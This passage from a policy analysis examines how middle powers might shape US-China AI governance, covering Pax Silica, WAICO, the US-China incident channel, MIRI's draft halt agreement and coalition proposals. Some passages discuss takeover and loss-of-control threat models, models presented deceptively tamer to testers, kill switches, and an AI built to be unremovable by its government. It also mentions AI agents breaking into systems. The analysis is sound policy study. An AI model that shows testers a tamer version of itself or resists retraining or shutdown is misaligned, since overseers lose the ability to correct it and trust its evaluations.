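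Pax Silica could still make a stronger coalition harder to build. One of the new working groups will cover "pro-innovation" policy, and officials from Australia, Singapore and the UAE will probably discuss regulation there with American colleagues. If access to chips later depended on that group's advice, a government might drop its support for mandatory tests without anyone asking it to leave the Call. Hindustan Times suggests that the real test of the declaration is whether partners' access to chips, minerals and energy changes. If a government's access changed in line with its position on AI rules, that would be good evidence that Pax Silica was dividing the coalition.

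The exception for "trusted partners" that G7 governments discussed in June is a more promising tool for dividing allies, because the United States could give the best models to countries that supported its policy and make others wait. The June order itself cut off all foreigners at once, which gave Germany, Japan and India the same complaint. If the United States had wanted to divide its allies, it would have exempted some of them.

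### China and the members of WAICO

China's help with technology and training in developing countries wins customers for Chinese companies and spreads Chinese technical standards. It may also win Beijing votes at the UN. China would have strong reasons to offer this help even if no other coalition existed.

They would be divisive if China made them conditional on staying out of Pax Silica or the Call, but it is not known to have done so. WAICO may still prove divisive over time, because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems and adopts Chinese standards will find it harder to join a group built around American ones. India has so far avoided this by staying out of WAICO, but it has a large technology industry and more bargaining power than most developing countries.

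China has used its mineral controls less selectively. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States alone, in retaliation for American chip restrictions. Allies that still received the metals therefore had some reason to keep their distance from American policy. China has since extended its suspension of controls on rare earths and battery materials until 10 January 2027, Hindustan Times reports. The suspension does not favor countries that leave an American group, so it looks more like part of the truce with Washington than a reward for potential defectors.

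WAICO's members are not known to have changed any Chinese position. They may well like Beijing's support for a leading role for the UN, more say for developing countries and wider access to technology, but China had already included these ideas in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, almost three years before WAICO began. WAICO therefore cannot be their source, although some of its members may have influenced them earlier through the UN or BRICS.

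WAICO is also only a few months old. Members that receive Chinese technology have little leverage to demand a concession from Beijing as large as foreign testing of Chinese models, and many may prefer more computing power to stricter tests.

China's partners may have more influence over the terms of Chinese help. A government that can also join Pax Silica, as Kazakhstan did, can ask Beijing for cheaper computing power or better training, and China might agree in order to keep American companies out. That would change what China offers its partners, but not how Chinese companies build or test frontier AI.

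## When Washington and Beijing settle matters between themselves

A veto protects an ally only if refusing a deal leaves things as they were. If the United States and China can carry out the deal without the ally, refusing may leave it worse off than before. This is the main objection to the idea that states with vetoes constrain the two leading powers. The objection became more pressing in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times and discussed AI with no third government present.

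### Go-it-alone power

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber developed this objection in *Ruling the World* (2000). He argued that some states join agreements that make them worse off than before, although scholars often assume that states join because they expect to gain. These states join because others can go ahead without them, which removes the option of keeping the status quo. Gruber called this ability to go ahead without others go-it-alone power. The states that have it need not threaten anyone, since their own cooperation makes staying out worse than joining.

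One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. A trade agreement between the United States and Canada had taken effect in 1989. In his account, Mexico's leaders would have preferred that agreement not to exist, but they could not undo it. Mexico risked losing trade and investment to Canada, so it sought an agreement too. Its president also wanted to make his market reforms hard to reverse, so fear of exclusion may explain only part of the decision.

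The earlier two-issue example shows the same effect. An ally wanted fairly strict limits on AI and full access to it. The ally refused a deal with strictness of 0.35 and access of 0.2 because the deal was farther from its ideal than the status quo. Suppose the two powers go ahead anyway and leave outsiders with access of only 0.1. The table gives each government's distance from its ideal point, so smaller is better.

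| Outcome | Strictness | Access | Ally | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing situation | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Ally joins the deal | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two powers proceed alone | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Two powers proceed alone, but the limits leak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The ally now has to choose between 0.81 inside the agreement and 0.91 outside it (lower is better), so it joins, although it was better off before, at 0.64. It cannot negotiate a return to 0.64 because the two powers do almost as well without it. They would raise its access to 0.3 at most in return for its signature, which would put the ally at 0.72.

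The last row shows what changes if the agreement depends on the ally. Suppose that without the ally's chips or inspectors, the two powers can't fully enforce the limits and achieve a strictness of only 0.1. They still prefer this to the existing situation, so they can go ahead without the ally. But the United States would now grant access of up to about 0.42 to bring the ally in and restore strictness to 0.35. The ally is better off than in the existing situation with any access above about 0.38. A state can therefore have influence without a full veto, provided that the agreement works much worse without it.

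Erik Voeten studied a similar problem in his 2001 article *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that authorises force, but the United States can also act outside the Council, alone or with allies. If the United States would rather act outside the Council than do nothing, a member that opposes force may accept a compromise, because a veto would only lead to American action on terms that member likes less. Members that doubt the threat may still refuse. In 1999, Russia and China would have blocked a resolution authorising force over Kosovo, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia without one.

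Go-it-alone power is strongest when cooperation between others leaves outsiders worse off. Limits on AI training might instead help outsiders. If American and Chinese companies stopped building larger models, a French or Emirati company that carried on could win their customers and hire their researchers. The two powers would then have to punish that company's government or cut off the company's chip supply, which takes more effort than leaving a country out of a trade deal.

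### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. They reached the agreement at their leaders' summit in Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered new boards for trade and investment, rare earths, aircraft and farm goods, but not AI. Days later Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that he was confirming earlier remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

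The new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls from its work, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out. But after Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

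This arrangement matters to other governments because the same delegations discuss AI risks, tariffs and export controls, and could trade concessions on one for concessions on another. For this reason, the Korea Times argues that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest. Otherwise, Washington could relax chip controls that an American ally had followed at some cost, in exchange for a Chinese promise on AI.

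Trump posted on 24 September, the morning of the Washington summit, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The two governments still announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, both governments' statements promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits" that would meet again by November. The White House added that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese ministry continued to call it AI.

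In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI security risks, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported.

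It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as Bessent had described. The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent later reported their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. But accounts of the summit do not mention a session where officials compared testing methods, and neither government appears to have published rules for the incident channel.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that he gave no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

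There is no public sign that Washington consulted its allies about any of this. Trump had an opportunity when he met allied leaders in Manila before flying to China, but the reported result of that stop was a trade agreement with Thailand. He may have briefed the other leaders privately, but a briefing would not have given them a say in the terms.

The guardrails remark also changes how to read Trump's opposition to international rules. In Shenzhen he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States would not permit "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A day or so later he welcomed joint limits with Xi. These positions are consistent if he objects mainly to rules that many governments write. The United States might then accept limits in talks with China, where other states have no seat, but refuse the same limits at the UN.

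### What the incident channel covers

The published terms do not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She thought anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

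Triolo also said that before either government could send a warning, each would have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warnings and assign technical staff to the channel. Chinese companies' disclosures have been patchy so far. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to the Korea Times.

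Earlier hotlines give little reason for confidence. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, the American defence secretary tried a crisis telephone link. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by Kimmel, a former American diplomat.

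China has also suspended talks with the United States over unrelated disputes. After the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022, China halted several military and law-enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change. It could suspend talks on AI for similar reasons.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more hopeful. He told The Straits Times that an alert system requires the two governments only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help each side find out quickly whether the other had attacked it.

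Other states cannot block the channel, because Washington and Beijing can run it without them. They also have little reason to try, since a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers would endanger everyone. But they do not receive the warnings sent through it. If an American agent broke into an Australian portal again, the channel would not require anyone to tell Canberra. An ally could ask Washington for a copy of each warning but could not compel it to provide one.

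### MIRI's draft agreement

A much stricter proposal also starts with the two powers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI.

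The draft agreement would limit the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let developers build stronger models within the limit.

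An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for starting with these two. Most frontier development happens there, so no agreement could work without them. A small council also has few veto players (parties whose consent is required), so it can change the rules quickly. The council could later admit states with great power or "specific leverage over AI development", which could describe the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan.

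The draft still aims for worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both powers stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join once those states understand the danger. The two powers could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt development elsewhere.

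Gruber's argument would apply here, since other states would have to choose between joining on terms they did not write and staying out under pressure. But the two powers would need those states' help far more than in his trade cases. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford, so inspectors would need to work in almost every country.

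Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that it would give up the American lead.

### Which agreements need other states

The two powers' ability to act alone therefore depends on what they agree to do. The table compares five possible agreements, from least to most demanding.

| Agreement | Chip suppliers | Foreign data centres | Verification | Need for other states |
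|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | No role | No role | Each side reports its own incidents | None |
| Exchange of testing methods | No role | No role | None | None |
| Tests of each other's models | Might supply secure hardware | Could serve as neutral sites | Proof that the tested model is the real one | Low |
| Limits on large training runs in the two countries | Records of sales help | Matter if companies move abroad | Inspectors at American and Chinese sites | Low at first, then rising |
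| Worldwide halt | Must track all new chips | Must admit inspectors | Inspections in almost every country | High |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that if American experts tested a Chinese model, they would need proof that the company was not showing them a tamer version. The company, in turn, would want to keep its weights secret. A sealed area of a processor that runs only code approved by both sides could help, but existing chips may not be secure against a determined state.

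Another proposed way to check a company's declared work is to rerun part of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The United States and China might find it hard to trust a site in either country, so a state such as Singapore could offer one. This would give it some influence, but the two powers could choose another host.

Limits on domestic AI training seem easier for the United States and China to agree on without other governments, since the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many data centres. Companies could also move their largest projects abroad, where host governments would decide whether to admit inspectors.

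Washington can depend less on other governments by keeping chips at home. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for instance with export controls, reduces the number of governments whose help is essential. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Trump administration increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did this, the United States would need fewer host governments for a deal with China, but would disappoint partners such as the UAE that want those data centres.

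If the United States and China agreed to train fewer large models, Taiwan's or South Korea's usual threat to withhold chips would lose much of its force, because a shortage would help enforce the limit. Threatening to sell chips to countries outside the agreement would be more damaging. Washington could try to block those sales under its claimed authority over foreign goods made with American technology, but it would still want the suppliers' sales records.

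Time also affects how much the two powers need others. Physical inspections could start now if both governments allowed them, but Scher and Thiergart expect most other verification methods to need years of research. Until then, a two-power agreement on AI training would rely heavily on inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. American allies with strong intelligence services could help find hidden chips in third countries, which may be their most useful contribution.

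### Rivalry and the competition for other countries

So far the two powers have agreed only on measures they can carry out without other countries. Their rivalry makes more ambitious joint action unlikely soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Both judgements came before Trump's remark about guardrails, but the remark included no details, so it is a weak reason to revise them.

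Each government suspects that the other wants to use AI safety to gain an advantage. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, and Beijing rejected the accusation. Kendra Schaefer argues in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. She also suggests, judging by Beijing's response to COVID-19, that it would close itself off after a major incident rather than share what happened.

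This distrust protects other states from joint restrictions on their access to AI. An American cut-off is less effective if Chinese companies will sell to the same customers, and each power has a reason to treat wavering countries well. But it hurts governments that want strict limits. If Washington and Beijing cannot agree on any limit, other states have no agreement to improve, and being able to buy from both sides does not make the models safer.

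The analyst Daniel Remler argued in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026 that Beijing uses the safety talks to win over third countries. The September summit partly supports this. Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and spoke of keeping AI under human control, hours after Trump had dismissed the need for new rules. Roytburg observes that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party, and that Xi's words closely matched those of speakers at the UN Security Council the day before. However, The Korea Times quotes Xi using the same phrase in July, so he did not borrow it for the occasion. China also wanted looser chip controls from Washington itself, which were among Xi's main requests.

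If Remler is right, the countries Beijing is courting have some leverage, because Beijing wants their approval. They could ask China to publish its companies' test results or to share incident warnings with WAICO's members. Pakistan, a WAICO founder, instead called for human control over AI at the Security Council and warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The warning was a complaint about American export controls and required nothing of Beijing.

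Chinese companies can also make a more practical appeal to other countries. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempt. The team used an open Chinese model instead. A government choosing a supplier may give that experience more weight than anything Trump or Xi says about human control.

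## Plans for a coalition with binding force

Several researchers have proposed coalitions of middle powers whose members would take on binding duties, which the existing statements do not impose. Some want a coalition to stop the most dangerous AI development, while others mainly want it to keep its members' access to American models or to build alternatives.

### Deterring everyone from building superintelligence

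The most demanding plan, by Alex Amadori and his co-authors, is for middle powers to sign a treaty that would deter every state, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence.

The reasons for these plans come from an earlier forecast, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that AI will eventually automate most AI research. The state with the best system would then improve it fastest, and its lead would grow until no other state could resist it. The forecast gives three possible endings to such a race between superpowers: one side dominates the world, people lose control of the technology and perhaps die out, or the losing side attacks first and starts a major war.

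A middle power that cannot compete might ally itself with one superpower and hope for good treatment after it wins. Amadori and his co-authors call this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the protector avoids a devastating war, builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if its protector later violated its sovereignty. American allies can still withhold chips, machines or military bases, but a country with superintelligence might no longer need them.

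The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that a lead in AI keeps growing. It acknowledges that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research. Competitors may also stay close by imitating the leader. If they do, siding with a superpower is less risky and the case for such a drastic treaty is weaker.

#### Entry terms and penalties

The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Governments could sign early to show that they were willing, without taking on the treaty's burdens or provoking a superpower while the group was still weak.

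The population condition would be harder to meet. By a rough count, the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, together with the whole EU, produce about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but have less than a tenth of the world's people. Adding India would meet both conditions, but India did not sign even that voluntary text at its launch.

Once the treaty was in force, the measures would become harsher in steps.

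1. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a state pursued dangerous AI research outside an agreed inspection system, members would tighten their export controls and impose targeted sanctions.
3. If it continued, they would move to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

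The treaty would specify in advance which research triggered which measure, and all members would act at the same time. A target would know what to expect, and no single member would stand out as having started the dispute. For the inspection system, Amadori and his co-authors would borrow from MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues wrote for a coalition led by the United States and China. This treaty would begin without either country.

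The import restrictions would be very expensive for members, whose companies could lose the American models they rely on unless the United States joined. In June 2026 European leaders lobbied Washington to end a cut-off of this kind, and under this plan they would have to impose one on themselves. The export controls would need the countries that supply chips, memory and chipmaking machines to join. If the Netherlands joined but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not, American developers would still have most of what they need.

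#### Pressure on one member at a time

A critic replying to the proposal online objected that Washington could threaten or reward members separately and make leaving early attractive, without having to fight the whole coalition. Amadori called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that desert. He added that governments with superficial motives would give in easily. He thought the coalition would hold only if its leaders truly feared extinction or permanent domination by the United States or China.

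Suppose, for illustration, that membership is worth 7 units to a state and Washington threatens it with tariffs that would cost it 20 unless it leaves. The state would lose 13 overall by staying, so it would leave unless the coalition's penalty for desertion was greater than 13. A penalty that heavy would also discourage governments from joining, since they could foresee being punished whether they stayed or left. The remaining members would have to enforce the penalty and would lose some of their own trade by doing so.

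Compensation might work better. If ten members shared the loss of 20 equally, each would lose 2 and still be 5 better off than it would be outside the coalition. The United States could defeat this by imposing the same tariffs on all ten, but that would hurt its own economy more than tariffs on one member would. The coalition would have to agree on compensation before the first threat, because a member under pressure could not wait for the others to negotiate.

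The same critic doubted that economic pressure would work if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was only two to five years away, because they might accept enormous losses for a chance at lasting dominance. Amadori replied that sanctions could at least slow their programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. However, the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which is difficult to stretch to computer research. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so the treaty's last step could cause the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

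### Helping Washington in return for guarantees

Tom Davidson recommends nearly the opposite in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He expects American companies to build superintelligence but thinks China could still win, so the United States needs help. He argues that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should provide that help and insist on access to frontier AI in return.

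Davidson wants foreign companies to get American AI models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and allied armed forces to get comparable access. He thinks this might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI developers compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of those assets.

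He suggests several ways to secure access. Governments could host data centres in exchange for guarantees, or buy large stakes in AI companies when they go public. They could also use so much American AI that cutting them off would be costly for the developer. The Anthropic case raises doubt about this last idea. The June order was costly for Anthropic, but the company still had to obey within hours because the decision was the government's. Heavy use gives a developer a reason to lobby for its foreign customers, but it also makes those customers more dependent.

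The main threat in Davidson's plan is that middle powers would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refused access and Beijing offered it. He concedes that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. The threat is hardly believable from Taiwan, which would be arming the state that threatens to invade it. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops partly because of China and North Korea. The Netherlands has more freedom, but Washington claims authority over ASML machines that contain American parts.

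Even a good bargain might not last, because the United States could break it once superintelligence made allied help unnecessary. Davidson therefore discusses "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. Washington would have to agree to them while it still needed allied chips.

Davidson's second stage is a safeguard in case middle powers lose their economic and military weight. They would first ask for a pause or slowdown, and would also demand that the United States design superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other nations or override their sovereignty. He argues, optimistically, that Americans could still become as rich as they liked, and would gain allies' cooperation by giving up an option they did not want to use.

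Davidson also explains why it might fail. The restriction would be binding only if the US government could never retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with a stronger one. Americans would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently. To confirm the result, foreign inspectors would have to judge whether any group of people and other AI systems could ever overpower the system, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Checking how developers had trained it would not be enough.

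Davidson's plan is in effect a Vassal's Wager with a contract, which tries to give the ally the recourse that the original bet lacks. The contract's strength depends on what the ally can still withhold. Davidson recognises that this leverage shrinks with time and wants governments to start pressing now. Allied governments may also be tempted to bargain separately, because Japan would have little reason to wait for Europe if it could get guaranteed access by itself.

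### Building technology together

Brookings would rather reduce what members lose when access ends. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country keeps control of how it uses the results. The group would concentrate on robots and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its cost.

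Members would finance much of this through existing government purchases. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Committing 1 per cent of that to joint AI products would provide €20 billion a year, twice the total public money the EU has offered for its large AI computing centres. Each government would commit a fixed share of its purchases in certain categories and let companies from other member countries compete for the contracts.

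The plan would discourage members from leaving by limiting the benefits to those who belong, as Pax Silica does. Countries and companies would get access to shared technology in proportion to what they contributed, and would lose it if they stopped contributing. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so no single government could block them.

Europe has tried both a strong and a weak version of such cooperation. Airbus had its own finances, binding orders from customers and responsibility for building aircraft, and it became a global manufacturer. Gaia-X, a project for shared European cloud computing, had a standards association but little capital, and no one was responsible for a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

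Money is the largest difficulty. Brookings estimates that the effort needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. World Trade Organization rules also limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, although they include security exceptions. The computing centres would probably still run on American-designed chips.

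Others want middle powers to compete at the frontier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes an EU-led group that would share the cost of frontier development and bet on new research directions. According to Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that competing at the frontier would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies were expected to spend in 2026. Davidson advises against trying because he doubts that middle powers could catch up.

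Washington might object even to the more modest plan. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that signed the American statement on AI opportunity. The draft warned that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was WAICO, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing the Pax Silica declaration, but the wording could also cover an independent group of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. If Washington sent it and made access to chips depend on compliance, that would provide the missing evidence of a wedge strategy.

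None of this would directly limit what American or Chinese companies build. A coalition with its own technology could refuse a bad agreement more easily, because it would lose less if the talks failed. But it would also have its own AI companies to protect, as Canada does with Cohere.

### Hedging and small groups

Governments do not know which of these plans suits the future they will face. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment sort the possible futures by how fast frontier AI progresses and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives (the "frontier premium"). In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. Developers keep improving the best models with huge amounts of computing power and learn to stop others from copying them, while American export controls hold China back. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a chokepoint is worth most to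 an ally in this world.

The other three combinations, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", involve slower progress, a smaller gap or both. Since nobody can tell which combination will occur, Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and protect themselves against the worst cases. They also warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan's current position in chips, for example, goes back to investments it made in the early 1980s.

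Hedging is sensible for one government, but it can weaken a coalition. A state that keeps its options open will hesitate to sign a treaty that closes some of them, and its partners will hesitate to rely on it. Hedging also adds little pressure for limits on AI unless several governments agree beforehand on when they would use their chokepoints.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, Liu (2026) proposes that countries seek security in smaller groups, where each member would supply something the others lack. She calls this "balanced interdependence". One of her examples is photonics, the use of light to move data in advanced AI chips. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies handle different parts of the supply chain, so none of the four countries controls all of it.

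Trust is easier to build among four governments than among forty, and each would lose something by leaving. But the photonics example includes the American company Lumentum. A group that needs an American supplier cannot easily pressure Washington, although including one might make Washington more careful about disrupting the supply chain. A small group also has few spare suppliers, so losing one member could stop production.

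Liu also cites Japan's use of a chokepoint in 2019, when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, which supports her preference for mutual dependence over threats.

### Coordination led by Britain

A coalition also needs an organiser. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends Britain, which could lead on AI security and gain influence by bringing other middle powers together. The think tank's policy paper *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends using Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build coalitions of willing states on different subjects.

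Some people close to the government have a similar idea. According to Enikos, Politico quoted a senior figure who described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Prime Minister Andy Burnham is aiming for the Manchester Compact, with Gordon Brown as his model. Brown chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis and brought rich countries together behind stronger financial regulation. Those countries had just suffered a common disaster, and the United States wanted a response as much as Britain did.

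Britain's dependence on the United States makes it a cautious organiser. On 22 September 2026, the day after Finland and Norway launched the Call, Burnham announced a new partnership with Washington on military AI and autonomous systems. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that some British policymakers already fear an American "kill switch". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle powerhouse* judges that Britain, outside the EU and without reliable American support, is too small to resist pressure from the countries that supply its AI. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says alliances would remedy this weakness by giving Britain leverage it does not have alone.

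Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will consider making companies report serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey, explains that such rules matter to states without a frontier developer because these states cannot regulate a model where a company creates it, but can set conditions for using it and decide what its developer has to prove. Leicht, whose view the survey discusses, thinks this approach never constrained frontier development much and now does harm. But if several countries required the same incident report, a developer would find it harder to leave all their markets than to leave one.

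Governments could also pool their testers. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) proposes joint safety institutions modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states created by treaty and fund jointly. He thinks these institutions would have to work closely with American AI companies. Such an institution would cost far less than a frontier model and could employ better experts than most members could afford alone. It would still rely on companies to submit their models voluntarily, unless members made testing a condition of sale.

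The success of these plans may depend on timing. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the political economy of AI made coordination close to impossible for now, and urged governments and companies to prepare for action after a crisis. A prepared text and a list of willing states would help if a disaster made Washington or Beijing receptive. But a crisis could also lead them to close their systems to foreigners, as Washington did in June 2026 after learning of a much smaller danger.

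### How the plans compare

The last column gives the form of constraint that each plan could produce.

| Plan | What members would have to do | What they threaten or offer | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint deterrence (Amadori) | Restrict AI trade with non-members, then impose sanctions or even use force | Economic isolation; free trade in AI for those that join | Bring in both powers |
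| Guarantees from Washington (Forethought) | Support the United States against China | Chips and diplomatic help; a turn to China if refused | Amend US terms on access |
| Shared technology (Brookings) | Commit public purchases and money | Contracts and shared computing for contributors | Amend, if members can afford to refuse |
| Hedging (Winter-Levy) | Invest in chokepoints and keep options open | Possible loss of a vital input | Block or amend, if members act |
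| Small groups (Liu) | Specialise and rely on each other | Continued supply | Delay a plan that needs their products |
| British coordination (Chatham House) | Agree on common positions and standards | A prepared text and a respected chair | Amend a G20 text, or bring in both powers if they are willing |

The joint deterrence plan has the strongest means of forcing a leading power to join, but its members would have to give up far more than any government has yet offered. The Brookings and Liu proposals require commitments that governments might make, but they would create less pressure for limits on AI.

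### What happened after the Ottawa landmine treaty

If the United States and China refuse to join, middle powers could still make a binding agreement among themselves. The 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is a useful test of whether such an agreement changes how countries outside it behave. Earlier talks in Geneva had worked by consensus and produced only restrictions on such mines. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

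Supporters negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no state had a veto. The United States took part and asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. China and Russia did not sign either. In Ottawa, 122 countries signed, including every NATO member at the time except the United States and Türkiye.

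American policy moved towards the mine-ban treaty, but unevenly. The treaty gave sympathetic presidents a standard to follow but did not bind their successors. It cannot explain the US suspension of mine exports in 1992, which came before it. President Bill Clinton later promised to join by 2006 if the armed forces found alternatives, but George W. Bush abandoned the promise. Barack Obama ruled out using anti-personnel mines except in Korea, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In late 2024 Biden nevertheless agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty.

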